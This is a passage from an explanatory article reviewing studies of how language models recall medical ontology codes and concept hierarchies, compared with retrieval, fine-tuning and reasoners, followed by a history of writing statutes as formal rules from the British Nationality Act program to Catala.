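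In the easiest version of the test, the researchers marked the phrases for the models, which only had to supply the codes. The table divides their answers into three groups.

| Model | Correct | Real code, but not the right one | Invented code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt required the models to give a code for every phrase, which may have encouraged them to invent some. When the models also had to find the phrases themselves, invented codes still accounted for 11% to 19% of the output. Born and colleagues emphasise a higher range, 20% to 55%, which counts each distinct code only once. If a model writes the correct code for high blood pressure a hundred times and invents five different codes, using each once, then about 5% of its output is invented, but five of its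 six distinct codes are.

A program could reject nearly all the invented SNOMED CT codes without a copy of the ontology, because they broke formatting rules. One of these rules is that the last digit of each code is a check digit, which must match a value calculated from the other digits.

The errors in the middle column are harder to detect because the codes belong to real concepts. Many were still close to the right answer. When Born and colleagues gave partial credit for similarity of meaning, Claude Opus 4.6's score on one measure rose from 12% to 40%. About 4% to 5% of the distinct codes were retired SNOMED CT codes, and some belonged to extensions by other organisations, such as the British National Health Service. Such codes could cause problems in an American hospital even when their meaning is right.

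The phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered "MCV" with 787-2, which is the correct code in LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. In those cases, the model identified the test correctly but gave its LOINC code instead of a SNOMED CT code.

### Does frequency matter after all?

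Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it. Bombieri and colleagues had found correlations above 0.9 between frequency and accuracy for their better models. The two results don't contradict each other, because the first concerns invented codes and the second concerns accuracy.

Bombieri and colleagues counted web pages that contained both a concept's name and its code, while Born and colleagues counted how often a concept appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries. Doctors may write "MCV" in thousands of summaries without adding its SNOMED CT code, and hospitals keep the summaries confidential. A concept can therefore be very common in hospital records while its code is rare in a model's training text.

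Hier and colleagues found evidence that supports this explanation when they compared nine properties of a term to see which best predicted whether a model would give the right code. The strongest predictors were how many articles contained the code and how often experts had used the term to annotate a disease or protein in a public database. The length of the term and its depth in the hierarchy mattered little. About 40% of HPO terms and 54% of GO terms had no annotations, and the models got the code right for fewer than one in 200 of these. Lunardi and colleagues found that how often people use a code in practice only weakly predicts whether a model can recall it.

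The two studies also differ in what they count as failure. When asked about a rare concept, a model may give the code of a more common one. This error lowers accuracy, which Bombieri and colleagues measured, but does not increase the number of invented codes. Their statistics also differ, because averaging over groups of concepts removes much of the random variation that weakens a correlation across individual concepts.

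So the studies are compatible, and the near-zero correlation does not show that exposure to codes is unimportant. Researchers could test whether exposure matters directly by counting the pages that give each SNOMED CT code next to its name and comparing the counts with the same models' accuracy.

### Looking codes up

Exact codes are hard to memorise but easy to store, so it makes sense to let the model look them up. Born and colleagues also tested this. The model picked out the medical phrases in a note, a program found the five SNOMED CT concepts whose official names were most similar to each phrase, and the model chose among them. Invented codes almost disappeared, with one from each of the two Claude models and none from GPT-5.2.

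Accuracy was still poor. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.23 with retrieval, compared with 0.61 without it. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds, and 1 is a perfect score. KIRI, an open-source program that relies on a dictionary, scored 0.78, although it had the advantage of training on other notes from the same relabelled collection. On another measure, which compares the labels character by character, retrieval improved Opus's score from 9% to 15%.

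The search step was weak. It returned only five candidates and compared phrases only with official names, ignoring SNOMED CT's synonyms. An abbreviation such as "MCV" has little in common with the full name of the measurement, so the right concept could easily be missing from the list. Born and colleagues say they wanted to study invented codes and did not try to optimise the search.

Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, got much better results with a richer list. They tested 33 models on ICPC-2, a classification for general practice, using 437 short expressions that people had typed into a search engine in Brazilian Portuguese. The search program used a thesaurus of 73,563 expressions, including slang and abbreviations, to give the models between 10 and 200 candidates. Of the 33 models, 28 scored above 0.8, and the best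 reached 0.87.

The search program accounts for most of the performance. A rule that always took its first result, without a language model, scored 0.804. GPT-4o scored 0.427 from memory. Giving it the search results raised its score by between 0.27 and 0.31, still below the rule's score. The best model scored 0.07 higher than the rule.

The task was also much easier than the one that Born and colleagues set. ICPC-2 has about 1,300 categories, while SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of concepts, and the models received short expressions instead of whole hospital notes. The two studies therefore don't show how well a good search program would work for SNOMED CT. In both studies, models seldom invented codes when they could choose from a list, and the ICPC-2 results depended heavily on the quality of that list.

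The models' main weakness was that they rarely declined to answer. For 16% of the expressions, the first ten results contained no suitable code, but the models usually chose a code anyway. Some assigned a code to an unintelligible expression. Human coders make many mistakes too. In a study cited by Anjos de Almeida and colleagues, 23 clinicians coded simulated cases, and only about half of their codes were appropriate.

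Such a system still depends on explicit knowledge. Belgium's health ministry and researchers in Amsterdam built the thesaurus, and Brazilian doctors published the translation with Brazil's health ministry.

### Training a model on codes

An alternative to looking codes up is to fine-tune a model on a list of names and codes, to try to store them in its weights. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in this way. For each set of codes, they chose 200 pairs, phrased each pair as five different questions, and trained the model on all the questions 20 times. They then tested it on these pairs and on others not used in fine-tuning.

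| Task | Training pairs newly right | Unseen pairs newly right | Unseen pairs newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO term to code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| HPO term to code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% |

The model memorised most of the GO codes in the training set, but this did not help with the rest of the ontology. Among unseen GO terms, it lost more codes than it gained, and the share it recalled correctly fell from about 2.4% before fine-tuning to 1.3% afterwards.

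Gene symbols were different because they carry meaning. A model that has learned how BRCA1 relates to "breast cancer 1" can apply the same pattern to other genes, but GO and HPO codes are arbitrary, so it has to memorise each one separately. The researchers found that the model's internal representations of gene symbols resembled those of the matching protein names more than those of other proteins, but found no such resemblance between GO or HPO terms and their codes.

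Pericharla and colleagues attributed the failure on HPO to the rarity of its codes in the literature, but a second study suggests that a model can learn many of these codes anyway. In *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained the same model on 800 HPO pairs, and the number it got right rose from 9 to 575 (71.9%). The training set was four times as large as the first study's, so the model's weights received four times as many adjustments. They also left out terms that experts had never used in annotations, which are the hardest to learn, so the result probably overstates how well the method would work on all of HPO.

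Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested the model after each of the 20 passes through the training set and recorded when it first got each code right. Before fine-tuning, they had also asked for each code 50 times with added randomness. If the model normally got a code wrong but produced it correctly at least once, they classified it as latent knowledge, meaning that it was already partly present in the weights. The model learned latent HPO codes after an average of 2.9 passes and the others after 11.4. The number of articles that contained an HPO code also predicted faster learning, but the number that contained the term did not, which again suggests that exposure to the code itself is what matters.

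The researchers also trained the model on 401 GO pairs and withheld another 401. It learned 61.8% of the trained codes but got only 45 (11.2%) of the withheld ones right. Even 11.2% may be too high. The model already knew 23 of the withheld codes and acquired 22 more during fine-tuning, which adds up to exactly 45, so the total seems to include codes that the model got right at some point and later lost.

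Such losses were common. Of the 44 GO codes the model got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during fine-tuning. Only about a tenth of the lost codes were in the training set, compared with 83% of those it retained. The numbers are small and the researchers call this result exploratory, but it suggests that training on new codes needs to include the ones the model already gets right. For SNOMED CT, developers would have to repeat this training with each monthly edition.

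### Training a model on definitions

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an ontology's information about its concepts. *OntoTune* (Liu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does this with SNOMED CT, without teaching any codes. For each concept, it prompts a model to write a text, such as a definition with a comparison of related terms, then repeats the prompt with the concept's definition, synonyms and broader categories from SNOMED CT added. It treats similar texts as a sign that the model has already learned this part of the ontology. It selects the concepts for which the texts differ most and trains the model to produce the second version without the added information.

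Liu and colleagues report that the resulting model outperformed existing medical models at naming a concept's broader categories and at answering medical questions. It also kept more of its original knowledge than a model they trained directly on the ontology's links. This kind of training is more likely to carry over to new cases than training on codes, because definitions and categories have patterns that a model can learn.

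The program selects texts because they differ, without checking that the second version is correct, so mistakes in that version can end up in the training data. Where SNOMED CT had no written definition, the model wrote one. The method also needs a finished ontology to start from.

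## Whether models know how concepts are related

To apply the exemption rule to the woman with gestational diabetes, a model has to classify gestational diabetes as a kind of diabetes, but it doesn't need the disease's code. Such relations matter more for reasoning than codes do, and they are easier to learn from ordinary text because authors state them and the names of concepts often contain clues to them.

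Language models correctly identify many relations between concepts. They reject a false relation more easily when the two concepts are unrelated than when they are similar, and they do worse on rare or specialised concepts. Their answers to connected questions can also contradict each other. Much of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced.

### How to test an is-a link

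Researchers test a model on an is-a link by asking a question such as "Is every case of gestational diabetes a case of diabetes mellitus?" They also include questions whose answer is no, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always saying yes. The choice of these negative examples largely determines how hard the test is.

| Question | Answer | Type of example |
|---|---|---|
| Is every case of gestational diabetes a case of diabetes mellitus? | Yes | True link |
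| Is every case of gestational diabetes a case of bone fracture? | No | Random pair |
| Is every case of gestational diabetes a case of type 1 diabetes? | No | Siblings (same parent) |
| Is every case of diabetes mellitus a case of gestational diabetes? | No | Reversed link |

A model can answer the question about fractures with only a vague idea of what diabetes is. It has to know how two forms of the disease differ to answer the question about type 1 diabetes, and which concept is broader to answer the reversed question. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) measured the effect of negative examples on models that answer questions about pictures. The models were usually right when asked about a random object that was not in the picture. They did somewhat worse when the object belonged to the same category as the one shown, and worst when the two were similar.

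Negative examples are hard to collect because ontologies seldom state that a link is false. They follow the open-world assumption, under which a statement that cannot be derived may still be true. A test that treated every missing link as false would mark a model wrong for correctly classifying osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of knee arthritis, which is one of the links missing from SNOMED CT.

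### An early test on four ontologies

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference*, tested RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words. They gave it the text "It is a [first concept]? ___, it is a [second concept]" and compared the probabilities of words such as "Yes" and "No" in the gap. In half the pairs, the first concept was a kind of the second, so guessing would score 50%. The other half were random pairs and siblings, which are concepts with the same parent. To avoid including true links that the ontology had omitted, the researchers used one of these other pairs only if the ontology listed nothing that belonged to both concepts and could treat the two as mutually exclusive without contradiction.

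They tested the model without examples and after training it on a few true and false pairs. The table shows the average accuracy of the larger version of RoBERTa.

| Ontology | No examples | 4 true and 4 false | 128 true and 128 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema.org (general) | 61.7% | 69.4% | 92.9% |
| Disease Ontology | 59.8% | 74.0% | 93.4% |
| FoodOn (food) | 60.1% | 71.6% | 92.2% |
| Gene Ontology | 54.6% | 67.6% | 91.0% |
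| Gene Ontology, with logical definitions | 50.4% | 56.9% | 90.2% |

In the last row, one item in each pair was a logical expression put into words, like "seed that derives from some sunflower".

The low scores without examples do not show that the model lacked the knowledge. On FoodOn, accuracy varied widely with the template and the answer words. A version of RoBERTa trained on biomedical text scored 49.7% on the Disease Ontology without examples, no better than guessing, but 96.3% with 256 examples. Those 256 examples were too few to teach it the ontology, whose full training set had 90,500 pairs, but they may have taught it how to apply what it already knew to this kind of question.

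The 256 examples may also have taught the model a shortcut. In a true link, the second concept is often a broad one from high in the hierarchy, while in a false pair it is usually more specific. A model could therefore score well by labeling a pair true whenever the second concept seems broad. Word2vec, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 66% to 73% on the first four tests with the same examples, so the words alone provided some clues to the answers. However, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal representations of four newer models encode links between individual concepts and their parents, as well as the difference between broad and specific concepts.

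The test also left out reversed links, such as "diabetes mellitus is a kind of gestational diabetes". Its negative examples had to pair mutually exclusive concepts, and these two overlap because gestational diabetes is a kind of diabetes mellitus. Yet models do sometimes get the direction wrong. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) asked models to infer general rules from observations, and a common error was to answer "All mammals are cats" instead of "All cats are mammals".

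### One-step medical facts

Is-a links are only one kind of relation. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 200 kinds, including which drugs are unsafe for which diseases and where in the body a disease begins. They turned facts from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links many medical vocabularies, into 3,000 statements for models to judge true or false. They made the false statements by replacing one part of a true one with another concept of the same type. One false statement was that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug.

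There were three false statements for every true one, so a program that always answered "false" would score 75%. The last column of the table gives equal weight to true and false statements, which lowers that program's score to 50%.

| Models | Overall accuracy | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLaMA-13B (medical) | 83% | 79% | 85% | 82% |
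| Meditron-7B (medical) | 82% | 74% | 84% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 83% | 69% | 88% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| Phi-3 series | 70% | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| Ministral-8B | 71% | 48% | 79% | 64% |
| Llama 3 series | 68% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 series | 59% | 46% | 63% | 55% |
| Always "false" | 75% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The last four groups of models, most of them small, did worse overall than the program that always answers "false". The GPT models did better, but they rejected nearly a third of the true statements. MeLLaMA had the best balance, so medical training seems to help more with relations than it did with codes. All of these models are now out of date.

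Accuracy ranged from 41% on signs and symptoms to 95% on proteins. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to rare conditions such as swallow syncope, in which swallowing causes fainting. The five hardest types of concept tended to appear less often in PubMed than the five easiest.

Giving the models relevant facts from a search program raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 85% to 96.5%. The search collection contained the same facts that the researchers used to write the questions, so the models often only had to recognise the answer. The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 56% to 34.5%. With the extra text, it accepted 96% of the true statements but rejected only 14% of the false ones.

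Some statements labelled "false" may be true, because the researchers checked them only against their own collection of facts. They considered this unlikely, since each type contains many concepts and a random replacement rarely produces a true statement.

This test is also hard to compare with others based on UMLS. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) found that 88% of the papers it surveyed had reduced UMLS to statements of the form "subject, relation, object". The papers also used different parts of UMLS, containing between 1.15 and 2.53 million concepts, but usually called their part "UMLS".

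### Model size and false positives

*When Does Bigger Help?* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza, 2026) compared 13 models, from one with 0.8 billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. It used two medical ontologies (one on emotions and one on biomedical investigations) and two on materials science. A search program added the ten most similar ontology entries to each prompt, so the study did not test memory alone.

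In one task, the models had to choose the right type for a term. On the emotion ontology, the smallest model found all the right answers (100% recall), but only a quarter of the answers it gave were right (25% precision).

A model can combine high recall with low precision by accepting every candidate, and the results for biomedical investigations fit this explanation. The test had 53 terms with ten candidates each. The smallest model's scores, 90.57% recall and 9.06% precision, are exactly what a program would get by accepting all 530 candidates. It would find 48 of the 53 right answers, because the search had missed the other five, and those 48 would make up 9.06% of everything it accepted. The result on the emotion ontology also fits, since the model found the right type for all 19 terms but accepted 76 candidates, or four per term. Even 100% recall is therefore not evidence that a model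 knows the subject if its precision is no better than that of a program that accepts everything.

GPT-5.6 Luna made the opposite mistake on the emotion ontology. It gave no wrong answers but found the right type for only one of the 19 terms, a precision of 100% and a recall of 5.3%. GPT-5.5 was more balanced. On biomedical investigations, it accepted 64 candidates, of which 45 were right.

The models did much worse at identifying is-a links. The table shows some of the results for the emotion ontology.

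| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | 4.8% | 61.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 8.7% | 60.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 15.4% | 59.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.9% | 55.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 55.6% | 36.8% |

The larger models were better at rejecting wrong links, but they found slightly fewer of the right ones. GPT-5.5's F1 of 42% was the highest for is-a links on any of the four ontologies. However, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was better at choosing types than the 122-billion-parameter version on all three ontologies that had this task, and GPT-5.5 beat the newer GPT-5.6 models in most tests.

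These scores probably understate what the models know. Only direct links counted as correct, so "gestational diabetes is an endocrine disorder" would be marked wrong if the ontology placed diabetes between them. The search step also seems to have limited recall. On one of the materials ontologies, no model found more than 19.3% of the links, not even the small ones that accepted almost everything. Babaei Giglou and colleagues attribute this to the abstract subject matter, but the search may have failed to supply the right concepts.

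*Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (2024) found similar weaknesses in 18 older models, which did poorly on specialised taxonomies and on the most specific concepts. The newer study tested GPT-5 models that also have successors, so its scores may not represent the best current models.

### The categories in ChatGPT's answers

Köhler and Neuhaus studied the top of the hierarchy, where an ontology distinguishes the most general kinds of things. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions such as how a monkey differs from a hammer, and noted that it contrasted a living organism with an inanimate object. They did not ask for its categories directly, because it tended to repeat philosophical theories that did not match the categories it used in other answers. They kept the categories that appeared consistently across conversations.

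| Category | Main divisions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete entity | Objects, occurrences | A stone; a bird flying past a window |
| Abstract entity | Concepts, values, processes, characteristics | Time; photosynthesis |
| Feature | Abstract or concrete | The roundness of a particular apple |

ChatGPT divided objects into natural and artificial, and natural objects into living and non-living. Much of this would be familiar to an ontologist, but some of it is odd. For example, ChatGPT classed an action such as a skateboard trick as concrete but a process such as a skateboard ride as abstract.

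ChatGPT normally treated "abstract" and "concrete" as mutually exclusive, but it did not apply them consistently. In one conversation it classified a shadow as concrete because people can observe it, and in another it gave the opposite answer to the same question because a shadow is not tangible. Within a single conversation, it described national flags as having both physical and abstract characteristics, then classified a flag as physical and not abstract. Its answers also changed on whether litter is an artefact and whether a glacier is an object or an occurrence.

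Köhler and Neuhaus suggest that "entity" may have meant "anything at all" in one of two answers about shadows and "physical object" in the other, although they warn against reading intentions into randomly generated text. An ontology would avoid this ambiguity by giving the two meanings separate names.

The study shows that such contradictions occur, but not how often, because the researchers did not use a fixed set of questions. They say most answers were consistent. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models.

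### Three answers that cannot all be true

Contradictions can also arise between answers that each seem reasonable. Suppose a model gives these answers:

1. Is every case of gestational diabetes a case of diabetes mellitus? Yes.
2. Is every case of diabetes mellitus a disorder of the endocrine system? Yes.
3. Is every case of gestational diabetes a disorder of the endocrine system? No, it is a complication of pregnancy.

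The third answer is wrong because gestational diabetes is both. A test that marks each question separately would give the model two points out of three and miss the contradiction. If the health service had a rule for endocrine disorders, the model might or might not apply it to the woman, depending on whether it first classed her condition as diabetes or answered directly.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Lin and Ng tested BERT on about 4,000 pairs of words. When BERT treated "A is a B" and "B is a C" as true, it also treated "A is a C" as true about 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, it contradicted itself as in the example. The rate may be different for today's chatbots, which are much newer than BERT.

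A reasoner would handle the three statements differently. From the first two, it would derive that gestational diabetes is an endocrine disorder. In SNOMED CT's logic, an editor could not even enter the third answer, because the logic has no word for "not". OWL 2 is more expressive, and an editor could record the denial as a particular case, x, that is gestational diabetes but not an endocrine disorder. The reasoner would then proceed as follows:

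- x is gestational diabetes, so by the first statement x is diabetes mellitus.
- x is diabetes mellitus, so by the second statement x is an endocrine disorder.
- The editor has stated that x is not an endocrine disorder, which is a contradiction.

The reasoner would report that the ontology is inconsistent. A program could list the statements responsible, but a doctor would have to decide which of them was wrong.

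Researchers can apply the same logic to a model's answers. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tests models with questions about time, space and family relationships, and measures inconsistency as the smallest number of changes that would make a set of answers consistent. The diabetes example needs only one change, but changing any of the three answers would work, so a model could become consistent by denying that gestational diabetes is diabetes.

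Models seem to be less reliable on statements that two concepts are mutually exclusive, which a reasoner needs to find many contradictions. *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026) cites research in which models identified is-a links much better than mutual exclusion.

### Newer tests that supply the ontology

Several recent tests give the model part of an ontology, so they measure reasoning more than memory. *Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* (2024) found that models usually derived is-a links well when the prompt contained a small set of axioms. Longer or more complex derivations are harder. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), the share of fully correct derivations fell from 80% on the original cases to 32% on a harder set. Formatting may explain part of the drop, since the share of answers in the required format also fell, from 92%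 to 52%.

A reasoner can handle the derivations, so that the language model only has to judge individual links. *NeurOWL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed 5% of the axioms from SNOMED CT, the Gene Ontology and FoodOn, then tested whether a system could recognise links that no longer followed from the remaining axioms. If the system's reasoner cannot derive that A is a C, the system looks for a concept B between them and has a language model judge the missing steps. Half the test links were false, and some of those were close to true ones. The best F1 was 0.970, compared with 0.667 for labelling every link true. This score measures the whole system, which also had the remaining 95% of the axioms to work with.

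In *OA-RAG* (Yang, Chen and Gao, 2026), the model instead chooses when to use a reasoner. It can submit a link to check whether it follows from the ontology, and the reasoner returns "Entailed" or "Not Entailed". The prompt includes a warning that "Not Entailed" does not mean "false", because the ontology may be incomplete. On questions from the same three ontologies, a model with 9 billion weights scored 59.7% using this method, compared with 49.7% for the best alternative. Some of the questions depended on prose definitions, which the model had to interpret itself.

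## Writing law as formal rules: from the British Nationality Act to Catala

A hierarchy of concepts can establish that gestational diabetes is a kind of diabetes, but somebody also has to write down the exception to the rule about free medicines. Programmers have been translating statutes into formal rules since at least the early 1980s. Some of the best-documented projects concern citizenship, tax and welfare benefits, where facts about a person lead to a definite legal result.

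These projects exposed gaps in statutes and a mistake in the software behind an official benefits calculator. Translating law into formal rules is slow and does not settle what vague terms mean.

### One section of the British Nationality Act

In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without help from a lawyer. The Act determines who is a British citizen. Sadri's group chose it because it was largely self-contained and so new that no case law had complicated it yet. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that the translation covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages and produced about 500 rules. The small computers of the time could run only about 150 of them.

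Section 1(1) gives citizenship to anyone born in the UK on or after 1 January 1983 who has, at birth, a parent who is a British citizen or has settled in the country. In simplified notation, it becomes three rules:

```
citizen_from(Person, Date) if
    born_in_uk(Person)
    and born_on(Person, Date)
    and Date is 1 January 1983 or later
    and parent_of(Parent, Person)
    and qualifies(Parent, Date)

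qualifies(Parent, Date) if british_citizen(Parent, Date)
qualifies(Parent, Date) if settled_in_uk(Parent, Date)
```

Capitalized words, such as `Person`, stand for any person or date. Each of the two ways a parent can qualify has its own rule, and the program checks the rules in turn.

Suppose someone asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program starts from the conclusion and looks for facts that satisfy each condition, asking the user for any it lacks:

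1. Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, which satisfies the first three conditions.
2. The user names William as Peter's father.
3. On 31 December 1982, William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right to live in the UK. Section 11(1) made such people British citizens the next day, so William qualifies.
4. Peter therefore became a citizen at birth. He is still alive and has not lost his citizenship, so the answer is yes.

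The user could type "why" to see what the program needed a fact for, or "how" to see the rules behind a conclusion.

### What the translation exposed

The researchers often had to rewrite finished rules when they reached later sections of the Act. Under section 50, for example, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but section 47 allowed children to become legitimate when their parents married. A man could therefore become a child's legal father years after the birth, so they had to attach a date to parenthood and change every rule that mentioned a parent.

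They also had to fill in details the Act left out. Section 1(1) does not state when a person acquires citizenship, so they assumed it happens at birth. They found less ambiguity than they had expected and could usually identify the intended meaning easily. But they made these judgements without a lawyer and tested the program on only a limited number of cases.

The program handles exceptions with a method called negation as failure. Section 11(2) excludes some people who would otherwise become citizens under section 11(1), so the rule for section 11(1) ends with the condition "not prevented by section 11(2)". The program treats this condition as satisfied if it cannot prove that section 11(2) applies. This method relies on a closed-world assumption, under which anything the program cannot prove is false, whereas ontologies such as SNOMED CT leave unproven statements open. The assumption is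 reasonable when a statute lists every exception and the program has all the relevant facts.

It gave the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that uses negation as failure throughout will reason as follows:

1. It cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent.
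2. It concludes that the baby has no qualifying parent.
3. It treats this conclusion as proof of the contrary and does not grant citizenship.

Parliament intended the opposite. The program must distinguish a lack of evidence that a parent qualifies from evidence that neither parent does. Sergot and colleagues found no fully satisfactory way to do this within their logic. Their version treats the baby as a citizen if either parent is unknown, and prompts the user for the parents' status if both are known.

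The Act also had no provision for what should happen under this section if the parents were identified later and neither had qualified. The reason for treating the child as a citizen would then disappear. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

### Vague terms and Leith's objections

Legal philosophers say that a term has open texture if its meaning cannot be fixed in advance for every case. H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but people can disagree about bicycles. The Nationality Act does not define phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English".

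Sergot and colleagues handled these phrases by giving conditional answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They considered adding rules of thumb from earlier cases, but these could not cover every new case. The program therefore reduces the legal question to a narrower one that a person still has to answer.

Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, restates objections he first published in 1986. He argues that developers of legal software relied on Hart's view that most law was settled and that doubt arose only at the edges. In his view, the meaning of a law emerges from a contest between two sides. He and a colleague interviewed barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules and said that the outcome of a case often depended on the judge. In disputes over alcohol licences, where a lot of money was at stake, lawyers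 would contest every word of the statute. A program contains only one reading, and Leith finds it absurd to imagine two opponents in court each waving a printout in their favour.

Sergot and colleagues had already made a narrower claim in the original article, where they wrote that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning, only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. They also thought that formalisation could help people draft better laws, and Home Office officials who had worked on the Act made a similar observation when they saw the program in 1984. According to Leith, Sergot later rejected most or all of his criticisms. Leith also points out that Robert Kowalski, who co-wrote the program, admitted in 2001 that logic programming had not replaced conventional languages. Kowalski's admission was about programming in general and does not show that statutes are unsuitable for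 formal rules.

Leith's interviews are good evidence about disputed cases, because those are the cases that barristers see, but they provide little evidence about routine ones. A tax office needs a program to calculate millions of bills, even if lawyers could argue about some of them. Leith's complaint that developers ignored their users is harder to answer. Bench-Capon and Coenen, who also worked on legal software, wrote that the Imperial College group's main motive was to demonstrate the power of logic programming.

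### General rules and exceptions in Catala

Catala is a programming language for statutes. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed it to match the way legislatures write, with the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes by several pages. They based it on prioritised default logic, in which a general rule holds unless a rule with higher priority overrides it. The law professor Sarah Lawsky had argued that this logic suits statutes best.

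"Catala: A Programming Language for the Law" uses section 121 of the US tax code as its main example. The section exempts profit from the sale of a home if the seller owned it and used it as their main residence for at least two of the previous five years. The exemption is limited to $250,000, but a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples who file a joint return. Another paragraph cancels the exemption if the seller used it for another sale in the previous two years.

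Catala represents a value with exceptions as ⟨exceptions | condition : value⟩ and calculates it as follows:

| Exceptions that apply | General condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | True | The general value |
| None | False | No value |
| Exactly one | True or false | The value given by the exception |
| Two or more | True or false | An error |

An exception can have the same form and contain exceptions of its own. The limit in section 121 becomes:

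⟨ ⟨ | couple meets the joint-return conditions : $500,000⟩ | always : $250,000⟩

A single person who makes a profit of $400,000 gets the general value, so $250,000 is exempt and $150,000 is taxable. For a couple who meet the conditions, the exception applies and the whole $400,000 is exempt.

In the Nationality Act program, the general rule needed an extra condition that referred to its exceptions. A Catala programmer can leave the general rule as it is and write the exception directly below the paragraph of the law that creates it. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program stops instead of choosing one. Such a conflict points to a programming mistake or a flaw in the law.

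### How lawyers and programmers work together

At the French agencies that Merigoux and colleagues studied, lawyers write a detailed description of what a program should do, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. Staff interviewed at one agency said that these descriptions were often ambiguous and that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers.

With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer go through the statute and copy each paragraph into the file. The programmer writes the code for it underneath, and the lawyer checks that the code matches the text. This brings out details that the paragraph leaves unstated. In section 121, for instance, the periods of ownership and residence do not have to overlap. A regulation defines a year as 365 days for this purpose, so "2 years" becomes 730 days.

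Formalising the first 15% of section 121 took four two-hour sessions and produced about 350 lines, including the text of the law. That part contains the most frequently used exceptions in the section, which one of the project's lawyers considered among the hardest in the tax code. The researchers estimated from this work that a small team could formalise the whole US tax code in a few years, but one partly finished section is a weak basis for such an estimate.

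It is also unclear how well lawyers can check the code. The researchers replaced a "less than or equal" sign with its opposite in part of the program, then showed that part to 18 law students in Paris who had never programmed. After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but five of the seven had missed the error and would have approved a faulty program. The researchers called the result encouraging for a two-hour course. The students were unfamiliar with American tax law, so specialists might do better.

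Merigoux and colleagues proved that the central steps of Catala's compiler, which translates Catala code into a form that a computer can run, preserve the code's meaning. This guarantees that the computer will follow the code, but not that the code follows the law. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, Merigoux (2022) holds the programmer responsible for capturing the letter and intent of the law.

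### An error in the French benefits calculator

The Catala team also formalised France's family benefits, which depend on the number of children in a household, its income and where it lives. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law.

When the researchers compared it with the government's online calculator, their test cases gave the same results. But the calculator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers read its source code, which is part of an open-source project called OpenFisca. They found that the code applied an income limit to families with one child in the overseas territories, although the law exempts these families. OpenFisca's developers corrected the error.

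The researchers found this mistake by reading the code after the automatic comparison missed it. It affected a calculator that gives people estimates, which is separate from the system that pays the benefits.

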